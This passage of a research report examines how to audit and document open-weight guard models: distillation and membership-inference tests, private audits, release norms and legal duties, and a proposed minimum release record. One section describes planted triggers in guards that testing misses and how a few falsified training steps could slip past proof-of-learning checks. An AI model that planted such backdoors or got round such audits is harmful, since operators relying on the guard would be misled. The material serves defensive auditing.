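For ordinary guards, an auditor could compare the probabilities that the guard and a suspected teacher assign to each verdict. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, do this for image classifiers, using artificial images on which the student is confident. They didn't test text classifiers, so the error rate for guards is unknown. Shared mistakes are another clue. Llama Guard 3 often labels synthetic personal data safe, and a guard that does the same may have learned to do so from Llama Guard 3 or from a dataset the two models share. The match is therefore a reason to ask the developer, but it doesn't prove distillation.

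### Testing whether a developer used a dataset

The contamination detectors described earlier use membership inference, which tries to determine whether a model was trained on a specific text. It works poorly on general language models, which are trained on huge corpora. *CheckMIABench* (2026) tested several methods on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none did significantly better than chance. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) used a more powerful method that trains many comparison models, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions.

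Fine-tuning leaves clearer traces, because developers use less data and often repeat it. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its public base to identify its training texts. On a small model with all its parameters fine-tuned, this method detected 39% to 83% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of other texts. Its average AUROC was 0.98 for full fine-tuning and 0.86 for LoRA, which Mistral used for Shieldstral. The method probably works less well on guards, because most learn to predict only the verdict.

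*Excess Separability* (2026) explains that testing a whole dataset is easier than testing one text because many weak signals add up. Suppose training shifts the average score of a text by a tenth of a standard deviation. For a single text, that gives an AUROC of about 0.53, which is too close to chance (0.5) to be useful. With 5,000 texts from the suspected dataset and 5,000 that the developer didn't use, the standard error of the difference is √(2/5,000) = 0.02 standard deviations, so the shift is five times the standard error and almost certainly real.

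*Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) warns that the test can be biased if the two sets don't come from the same distribution. If the unused texts are newer or written in a different style, the model may score them differently even if it trained on neither set. A dataset whose creators split it at random into training and test parts is a good candidate for this comparison, but only if the guard's developer didn't train on the test part.

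### Behaviour that inspection can't find

Theoretical work in cryptography shows that, under common assumptions, the trainer of some kinds of model can plant behaviour that no practical inspection of the finished model will reveal.

Even a crude trigger, such as the secret phrase mentioned earlier, is hard to find by testing. If the phrase is five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ sequences to try. The guard would look normal in every test described above, including a perfect result on 300 harmful messages, because none of the test inputs would contain the trigger.

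Many developers build on other people's models and data. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that long supply chains like these make it easier for one participant to introduce harmful behaviour and harder to establish who is responsible.

For this reason, training records matter even for a guard that passes every test. A trigger that is invisible in the weights may be obvious in the data, for instance as a group of threats that all contain the same odd phrase and are labeled "safe". An auditor with the corpus can search for such groups. If somebody altered the weights after training, the corpus would look clean, and only repeating the training exactly would reveal the change.

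Records can also make an inference about origin much stronger. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) uses the fact that language models remember recent training examples better than earlier ones. A developer that has recorded the order of its training data can check whether a suspect model tends to remember examples better the later they appear in that order. Across more than 40 fine-tuned models, the probability of such a close match with the recorded order arising by chance was about one in 100 million or less in all but six cases.

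### Audits that keep the data private

A developer that can't publish its corpus can still let somebody check it. The three main options differ in whom or what the user has to trust.

| Type of audit | Who or what the user trusts | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted reviewer | The reviewer's honesty and skill | Days or weeks of specialist work, plus a confidentiality agreement | Usable now |
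| Secure hardware | The chip's manufacturer and the audit program | Special processors, engineering work and some loss of speed | On sale, but uncommon for auditing training data |
| Cryptographic proof of training | The mathematics and the proof software | Far more computation than the training itself | Research stage for models as large as most guards |

A developer can let a trusted reviewer read the data under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the findings. This could answer most of the open questions about current guards. For example, a reviewer could count how many benchmark prompts are in Shieldstral's corpus, or check HaloGuard's Hindi translations. Finding no errors in a random sample of 300 labels would put an upper bound of about 1% on the corpus's error rate, by the same calculation as for missed messages. The reviewer also needs evidence, such as a signed training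 record, that the developer supplied the corpus it used for training.

Secure hardware can run an audit without any person seeing the data. The processor keeps its memory encrypted or isolated, even from the machine's owner. It runs an audit program that both sides have approved and signs a statement of which program ran on which data. The program might release only the number of test prompts it found in the corpus. Astroware trained HaloGuard on NVIDIA H100s, which support this kind of protected computing. However, researchers with physical access to a machine have extracted secrets from several secure chips.

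A developer can go further by publishing a fingerprint of the corpus and a cryptographic proof that running a stated training program on that corpus produces the released weights. Anyone can verify the proof, and it reveals nothing else about the data. Producing it means proving the arithmetic of every training step, so published demonstrations have mostly used networks far smaller than a guard with several billion parameters. A reviewer or an audit program would still have to examine the corpus for wrong labels and planted triggers, because the proof can't rule out either.

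The developer can instead save the model's state throughout training, so that an auditor can repeat a random selection of steps, which takes less computation than repeating the whole run. Thakur and Khoury note that this approach, called proof-of-learning, can't help with models whose developers kept no such records. It also works best if the training is exactly reproducible, since otherwise the auditor has to allow for small differences, which a developer could use to hide a change. If a developer falsified 1% of the steps, repeating 300 random ones would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one. But planting a trigger may take only a few steps. The smaller HaloGuard's training took about 16,500 steps by one of Astroware's counts, and if ten of them were false, 300 checks would have only a 17% chance of catching at least one. For a guard that trains in eight hours, repeating the whole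 run is the better check.

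## What release norms exist, and what would an adequate one require?

No current norm seems to require developers of small guard models to disclose publicly where their labels came from or what changed between versions. Three voluntary efforts deal with open safety tools: a documentation form drafted at a 2024 meeting, the ROOST Model Community, and an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance. Legal requirements are stricter for the general models that guards are built on, but most small guards are probably not covered. Together, the voluntary efforts and a few unusually open releases already contain most parts of a better norm.

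### The Columbia Convening's form for content filters

On 19 November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought more than 45 AI researchers, engineers and policy specialists to San Francisco to discuss openness and safety. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, which include a standard form for describing guards and other content filters, because developers find them hard to compare. Its 16 fields include harm categories, languages, size, licence, output format and how much text the filter can process at once. The group completed the form for 20 filters, including Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard.

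An operator could use this form to rule out a guard that doesn't cover Portuguese or returns no score. It is much less useful for judging provenance. One field lists what the developer released, and only four of the 20 entries mention a training dataset. No field records who labelled the data, whether it overlaps with public tests, or which revision the entry describes. The performance field contains no test scores, and 14 entries just refer the reader to the model card.

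The text of the proceedings goes further than the form. It recommends traceability, a practice from safety-critical engineering in which developers document everything that goes into a product, including data sources and human labour. For a guard model, this would include the annotators and their instructions. But nobody enforces these recommendations. A Mistral employee co-wrote the proceedings, and 14 months later the company released Shieldstral without naming its public training datasets.

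### The ROOST Model Community

Columbia and Mozilla later launched ROOST, which started its Model Community in October 2025 alongside the release of gpt-oss-safeguard. The community runs office hours, publishes guides and shares "policy packs", which are ready-made policies for guards that accept a policy as text. Its models now include Shieldstral, Zentropi's CoPE-B and a suicide-prevention guard from the research institute Mila.

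In the community's founding document, ROOST defines an open safety model as one that is free to access, runs on any platform, and was fine-tuned by its developer for online safety work. ROOST also prefers licences that allow commercial use and don't restrict what users do with the outputs, because platforms may have to report illegal material to the authorities. The definition doesn't cover training data, labels or version history.

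Before admitting a model from an official partner, ROOST also checks that it meets separate eligibility criteria. Those criteria can't include a public list of training datasets, because ROOST admitted Shieldstral without one. Ponak's *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* nevertheless places it in a "growing set of open, auditable safety models", although outsiders can audit only the model's verdicts and not the labels it was trained on.

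ROOST's only formal means of enforcement is deciding which partners to admit. This is weak because partners get promotion, help with documentation and feedback from users, which a large company can do without. ROOST also applies gentler pressure through Coop, its free review software, which reserves space for a model card beside every outside classifier it connects to. If the developer hasn't written a card, ROOST leaves the empty fields on display. Persuasion has had some success with Roblox, which added a testing tool to version 2.0 of Sentinel, its system for detecting adults who groom children, after community feedback. According to ROOST, other platforms can now tune Sentinel on their own labelled data.

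CoPE-B is an example of what a cooperative partner provides. ROOST reports that CoPE-B's model card covers the training method, known biases, limitations and the recommended prompt format. The model has 25 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion for each piece of content.

*Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) introduces a guide that ROOST and the company Musubi published in October 2026. The guide advises operators to ask how accurate a model is on their own policy, what it costs at their scale, how fast it is, and how easily they can steer it when the policy changes. Its second part explains when to pass difficult cases from a small model to a larger one and how to set thresholds. The criteria suit the small, fast, policy-reading guard that Musubi launched the same day, but they are sensible.

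An operator can answer all four questions just by running the model, without the developer's help. That makes the guide practical, but none of the questions covers where the model came from. In the Shieldstral announcement, Ponak describes the risk that a policy-reading guard can score well because the judgment it learned in training happens to match the operator's rules, then fail when the rules differ. In ROOST's own tests, Shieldstral followed detailed policies better than short ones. A description of the training labels would give operators some idea of where the guard's built-in judgment differs from theirs, so they could test those cases first.

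### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA and partners including Hugging Face, IBM, Microsoft and Mistral launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 to build and share open tools for defending AI systems. Members contribute software and models, but the launch statement sets no conditions on how they document them. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* cites an intrusion at Hugging Face in the same month as a reason for the launch. Closed models had blocked parts of the forensic work because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers, so Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, to analyse the actions of the agents involved.

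The Linux Foundation, another founding partner, concedes in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) that modified versions of open models can be hard to trace and that "openness alone does not guarantee trust". It proposes testing, shared standards and oversight, but no specific rule for releases.

On 4 August, when the alliance had more than 120 members, the Linux Foundation asked for comments on a first set of guidelines, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, organisations would confidentially report security incidents and near misses, and the exchange would warn those affected, look for recurring failures and publish advice. This could help users of guard models, for instance if somebody discovered planted examples in a public dataset. But the exchange could warn the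 right operators only if it knew which guard models were trained on that dataset, and SAFE doesn't ask developers to list their training data.

The same announcement describes a stricter practice for NVIDIA's "agent skills", which are packaged instructions for AI agents. NVIDIA scans, signs and documents each skill so that users can tell what it does and whether anyone has changed it. The announcement also lists Shieldstral among members' contributions, but mentions only its open weights and licence.

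### Small guards under the EU AI Act

The European Union amended its AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The changes took effect on 27 July, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The law firm DLA Piper stresses that the rules for general-purpose models remain in place, and none of the eight main changes listed in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) rewrites the duties of those models' developers.

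The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Its provider must publish a summary of the training content and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. These duties apply even to models under a free and open-source licence, which are exempt from some other paperwork unless they pose systemic risks. The European Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

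A guard that only returns a verdict performs one task, so it doesn't seem to fit this definition. A policy-reading guard accepts many different questions, but it still only classifies content. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a general model takes on its provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. If the developer can't find out or estimate the original model's computation, the limit is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²².

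The larger HaloGuard is far below that limit. Astroware trained it for 31 hours on two H100 processors, each of which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision normally used for training. The total is therefore at most about

31 × 3,600 × 2 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁰,

which is 150 times less than the limit. Astroware almost certainly doesn't have to publish a training summary.

Mistral's position is less clear, because it built Shieldstral from its own general model. The guidelines treat a provider's further training of its own model as part of that model's life cycle. If that applies here, the summary for Ministral 3B should also cover Shieldstral's data. If Shieldstral counts as a separate, narrow classifier, no summary is required. Even a full summary would leave out much of what matters for a guard, since the official template covers the main sources of data but not how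 annotators labelled it or how often they agreed.

Another exemption applies when a company builds a guard into a high-risk system, such as a tool for screening job applicants. Suppliers normally have to give the builder of such a system the technical information it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model, though the Act encourages them to publish model cards. According to Orrick, most of the high-risk rules due in August 2026 will now start in December 2027.

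One of the 2026 changes could still increase demand for evidence about guards. Since 2 December, the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems not designed for this purpose if such output is foreseeable and the provider lacks reasonable and effective safeguards. A company that uses an open guard as its safeguard may have to show that the guard works. The Act doesn't require the guard's developer to help, so the company would need to run its own tests.

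Bias audits may also become easier. Orrick reports that the amended Act gives more organisations a legal basis for processing sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems had this legal basis. A guard developer could use it to compare error rates across ethnic groups, but is not required to.

### California's training-data law

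California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, the types of labels and any use of synthetic data. For a guard model, this summary would be more informative than the EU one.

The law probably covers few guards, though. It defines generative AI as a system that produces synthetic content, such as text or images, that emulates its training data. An encoder that outputs a label doesn't meet that definition. A guard that writes out its reasoning might, and even one that writes "unsafe" technically generates text. But the law exempts systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure "security and integrity", which includes resisting malicious, fraudulent or illegal actions. A prompt injection detector would have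 a good claim to this exemption, stronger than that of a guard that removes rude but lawful posts.

### Full disclosure in Apertus 1.5

Apertus 1.5 is a much larger project with a much fuller release. It consists of two general language models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes full openness as extending to weights, data, code, recipes and values. "Values" refers to a published charter of principles that guided part of the training. Astroware's constitution plays a similar role for HaloGuard, but outsiders can read only a few of its entries.

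The team trains only on openly available data and publishes a list of every dataset with its version and licence. It also releases the fine-tuning examples and the pairs of better and worse answers used in later training. The report's appendices cover the models that wrote the answers, the prompts for the model that judged them, and the removal of test items from the fine-tuning data. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the team published a separate repository for each of five stages, from the base model to the final version. If the final model behaves oddly, an outsider can test the earlier stages to find where the behaviour began.

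A small team could follow the example of Apertus 1.5, even though more than 100 people worked on it. Much of their effort went into processing trillions of tokens of text, images and audio and training on them, which guard developers don't have to do. A guard may have a couple of dozen data sources and one or two training stages. Listing the sources takes hours if the team kept notes, and each saved copy of a 4-billion-parameter model takes up only 8 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If Mistral had published the two trained checkpoints that it blended into Shieldstral, outsiders could inspect them.

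Small teams could also copy how Apertus handles updates. Users must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading the models, and the team can then notify them of changes. With a similar system, NVIDIA could have written to everyone who had downloaded its first Aegis guard when it fixed the prompt template. But users have to identify themselves, which discourages some and complicates automatic downloads. An optional mailing list would avoid both problems but reach fewer people.

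The rule of training only on open data is harder to follow because some guard models need private or illegal material. A small team can describe that data instead of releasing it.

### A minimum release record

A guard developer who can't publish everything can still publish a short record of the facts users need most. The nine items below come mainly from existing practice and proposals. The dataset list and the details of generated data follow Apertus. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI already requires a description of labelling. The overlap check follows the contamination record that Angulo and colleagues propose, and the signature follows the OpenSSF standard. The costs are rough estimates for a small team that kept notes during training.

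| Item | What to publish | Failure it helps prevent | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Name and revision hash | Users don't know which licence terms or flaws the guard inherits | Minutes |
| Data list | Each source with its version, licence and number of examples used | Nobody can tell which guards trained on a faulty dataset | One day |
| Labelling | Who or what labelled the data, the instructions, and the agreement rate on a sample | Users mistake machine labels for human ones, as happened with WildGuardMix | Two to three days |
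| Generated data | Models and their versions, dates, prompts and settings | Outsiders can't trace a blind spot to the model that caused it | Two hours |
| Overlap check | Tests searched, method and number of matches | A guard that memorised a test looks skilful | Half a day |
| Template and threshold | Exact prompt, cut-off score and treatment of every label | The same weights give different verdicts, as the two thresholds for the smaller HaloGuard could | One hour |
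| Signature | A signed list of all files and their hashes | Someone with a stolen password replaces the files unnoticed | One hour, then minutes per release |
| Changelog | What changed in each revision, and how many verdicts changed on a fixed test | A category code changes meaning, as S10 did in Llama Guard | An hour per release |
| Maintainer | A named contact and the date when support ends | Users who find a fault have nobody to tell | A few hours a month |

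The first release would take about a working week, roughly half of it spent on labelling. To measure agreement, two people could each relabel the same 500 random training examples without seeing the original labels. At one minute per example, each person would need a little over eight hours. If a reviewer's labels match the originals on 90% of the examples, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points, precise enough to tell a carefully labelled dataset from a careless one. Where harmful examples are rare, the team should also report agreement corrected for chance.

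The data list needs to include the original licence of each source, even if the developer releases the guard under a single licence. According to *NVIDIA Lends Support to OpenMDW Licensing Framework for AI Models*, the OpenMDW licence covers a model's weights, documentation, training data and outputs together. This is convenient for developers, but they can't use it to grant rights over somebody else's dataset.

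Some teams already do much of this. Górski and colleagues cover the first five items for Baszta, at least in part. Mistral could complete the record for Shieldstral without publishing any training examples.

### The burden on volunteers

A week of documentation is a lot to ask of someone who trains a guard over a weekend and gives it away. Documenting a guard as small as SupraLabs's could easily take longer than training it. If a norm deters such people from releasing their guards, users may lose useful guards without gaining any extra documentation.

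Automation would help, because a training program can save the base model's hash, the dataset versions and the settings without extra work from the developer. "Unknown" should also be a valid entry. A volunteer who reuses public labels can then cite their source and enter "unknown" for the agreement rate, so users will at least know that nobody measured it.

Maintenance is harder to automate because somebody has to answer messages and fix faults, so the record includes an end date for maintenance. A guard marked "unmaintained since March" is still usable, and an operator who sees the note can plan to replace it.

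### Legal exposure

A developer who lists every dataset may provide evidence for a lawsuit, because the list might include a collection with a non-commercial licence or texts copied without permission. Withholding the list makes a claim less likely, though it doesn't make such use lawful. It also passes some of the risk to operators, who may be using the guard in ways its sources don't allow.

A public norm can't remove this incentive, but the confidential review described earlier can reduce it. The developer would publish the reviewer's name and findings, such as "three sources exclude commercial use". Operators would learn about the restriction without getting a list of possible plaintiffs, but nobody could search such a record for a faulty dataset.

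Publishing error rates creates a similar exposure, as OpenAI's child-safety classifier showed. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) suggests a closed evaluation server for such classifiers. A trusted organisation would keep a secret test set, run each developer's model on it and return the results, broken down by group, in a standard format. Every developer would face the same test, so the first to publish would look less bad. For general guards, such a server would also make it much harder to train on the test.

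The same article explains why voluntary documentation has spread in some markets and not in others. Developers can choose among hundreds of general AI models, so a good model card can win users. Fewer than five companies sell classifiers for new child abuse images, and their customers can't easily switch. Some customers can't even find out whether a classifier was trained on confirmed abuse images or combines a nudity detector with an age estimator, two methods that fail in different ways. The market for open guards is more like the one for general models, with many free alternatives, so operators could reward good records by choosing guards that have them. They haven't visibly done so on any scale yet, perhaps because scores are easier to compare than records.

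### Paperwork that nobody checks

A complete record can still be wrong, as the conflicting figures in Astroware's long technical report show. If developers fill in a record only because a catalogue requires it, they may copy old text or describe what they planned instead of what they did. Users might then trust the guard more than they should.

Outsiders can check about half of the record themselves. They can compare the weights with those of the stated base model, verify the signature, compare file hashes with the changelog and write to the maintainer. The developer could make the template and threshold testable by adding 100 sample prompts with the guard's exact scores. Anyone who gets different scores would know that their setup differs. LF AI & Data (2025), the Linux Foundation group behind the Model Openness Framework, already lists sample outputs as an optional part of a release.

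The entries on data, labels, generated examples and overlap are the most informative about a guard's judgment, but they are harder to verify because someone with access to the corpus has to check them. A catalogue could have a reviewer examine a random tenth of its records each year, which would make false entries risky with much less work than checking every record.

Outsiders can also grade the documents. The AI Accountability Lab scores the training-data documentation of general-purpose models, using methods adapted from data-quality assessment. Such scoring can expose vague or missing answers, but not precise answers that are false.

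### Requirements that depend on use

The same record would be too much for a student's experiment and too little for a guard that screens messages about suicide, so three tiers would work better than a single standard.

| Use | Required | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Research and hobby projects | Base model, data list, template and threshold, changelog; "unknown" allowed | None before release |
| Products open to the public | All nine items, plus sample prompts with scores | A catalogue or the operator reruns the samples and verifies the signature; random reviews |
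| Child safety, self-harm, dangerous biology, or any case where the guard is the only barrier | All nine items, error rates by group and language, and a signed training record | A reviewer with access to the data, and a closed evaluation server where one exists |

The first tier would take about a day. It resembles the lowest class of LF AI & Data's Model Openness Framework, which requires a data card describing the training data but not the data itself. Unlike the framework's classes, which depend on how much a developer releases, these tiers depend on what happens if the guard fails.

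Developers of open guards can't control who uses them, and a hobby project may end up in an app for children. Whoever deploys or recommends a guard should therefore be responsible for ensuring that it meets a higher tier. An app company that wants to use a first-tier guard could pay for the missing checks, persuade the developer to do them or choose another guard. Volunteers could still publish experiments, and the company that profits from the guard would bear the cost.

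Someone still has to keep the records in one place. *Toward Community-Governed Safety*, a post written around the launch of gpt-oss-safeguard, proposes public registries of community-developed safeguards. ROOST seems the best candidate to run one for guards, since it already admits models, publishes a selection guide and displays empty model cards in Coop. It could start by adding fields to those cards for label source, overlap with public tests and exact revision. It could also add a fifth question, about provenance, to its guide. Hugging Face could reach far more people by showing the same fields on every guard's download page.
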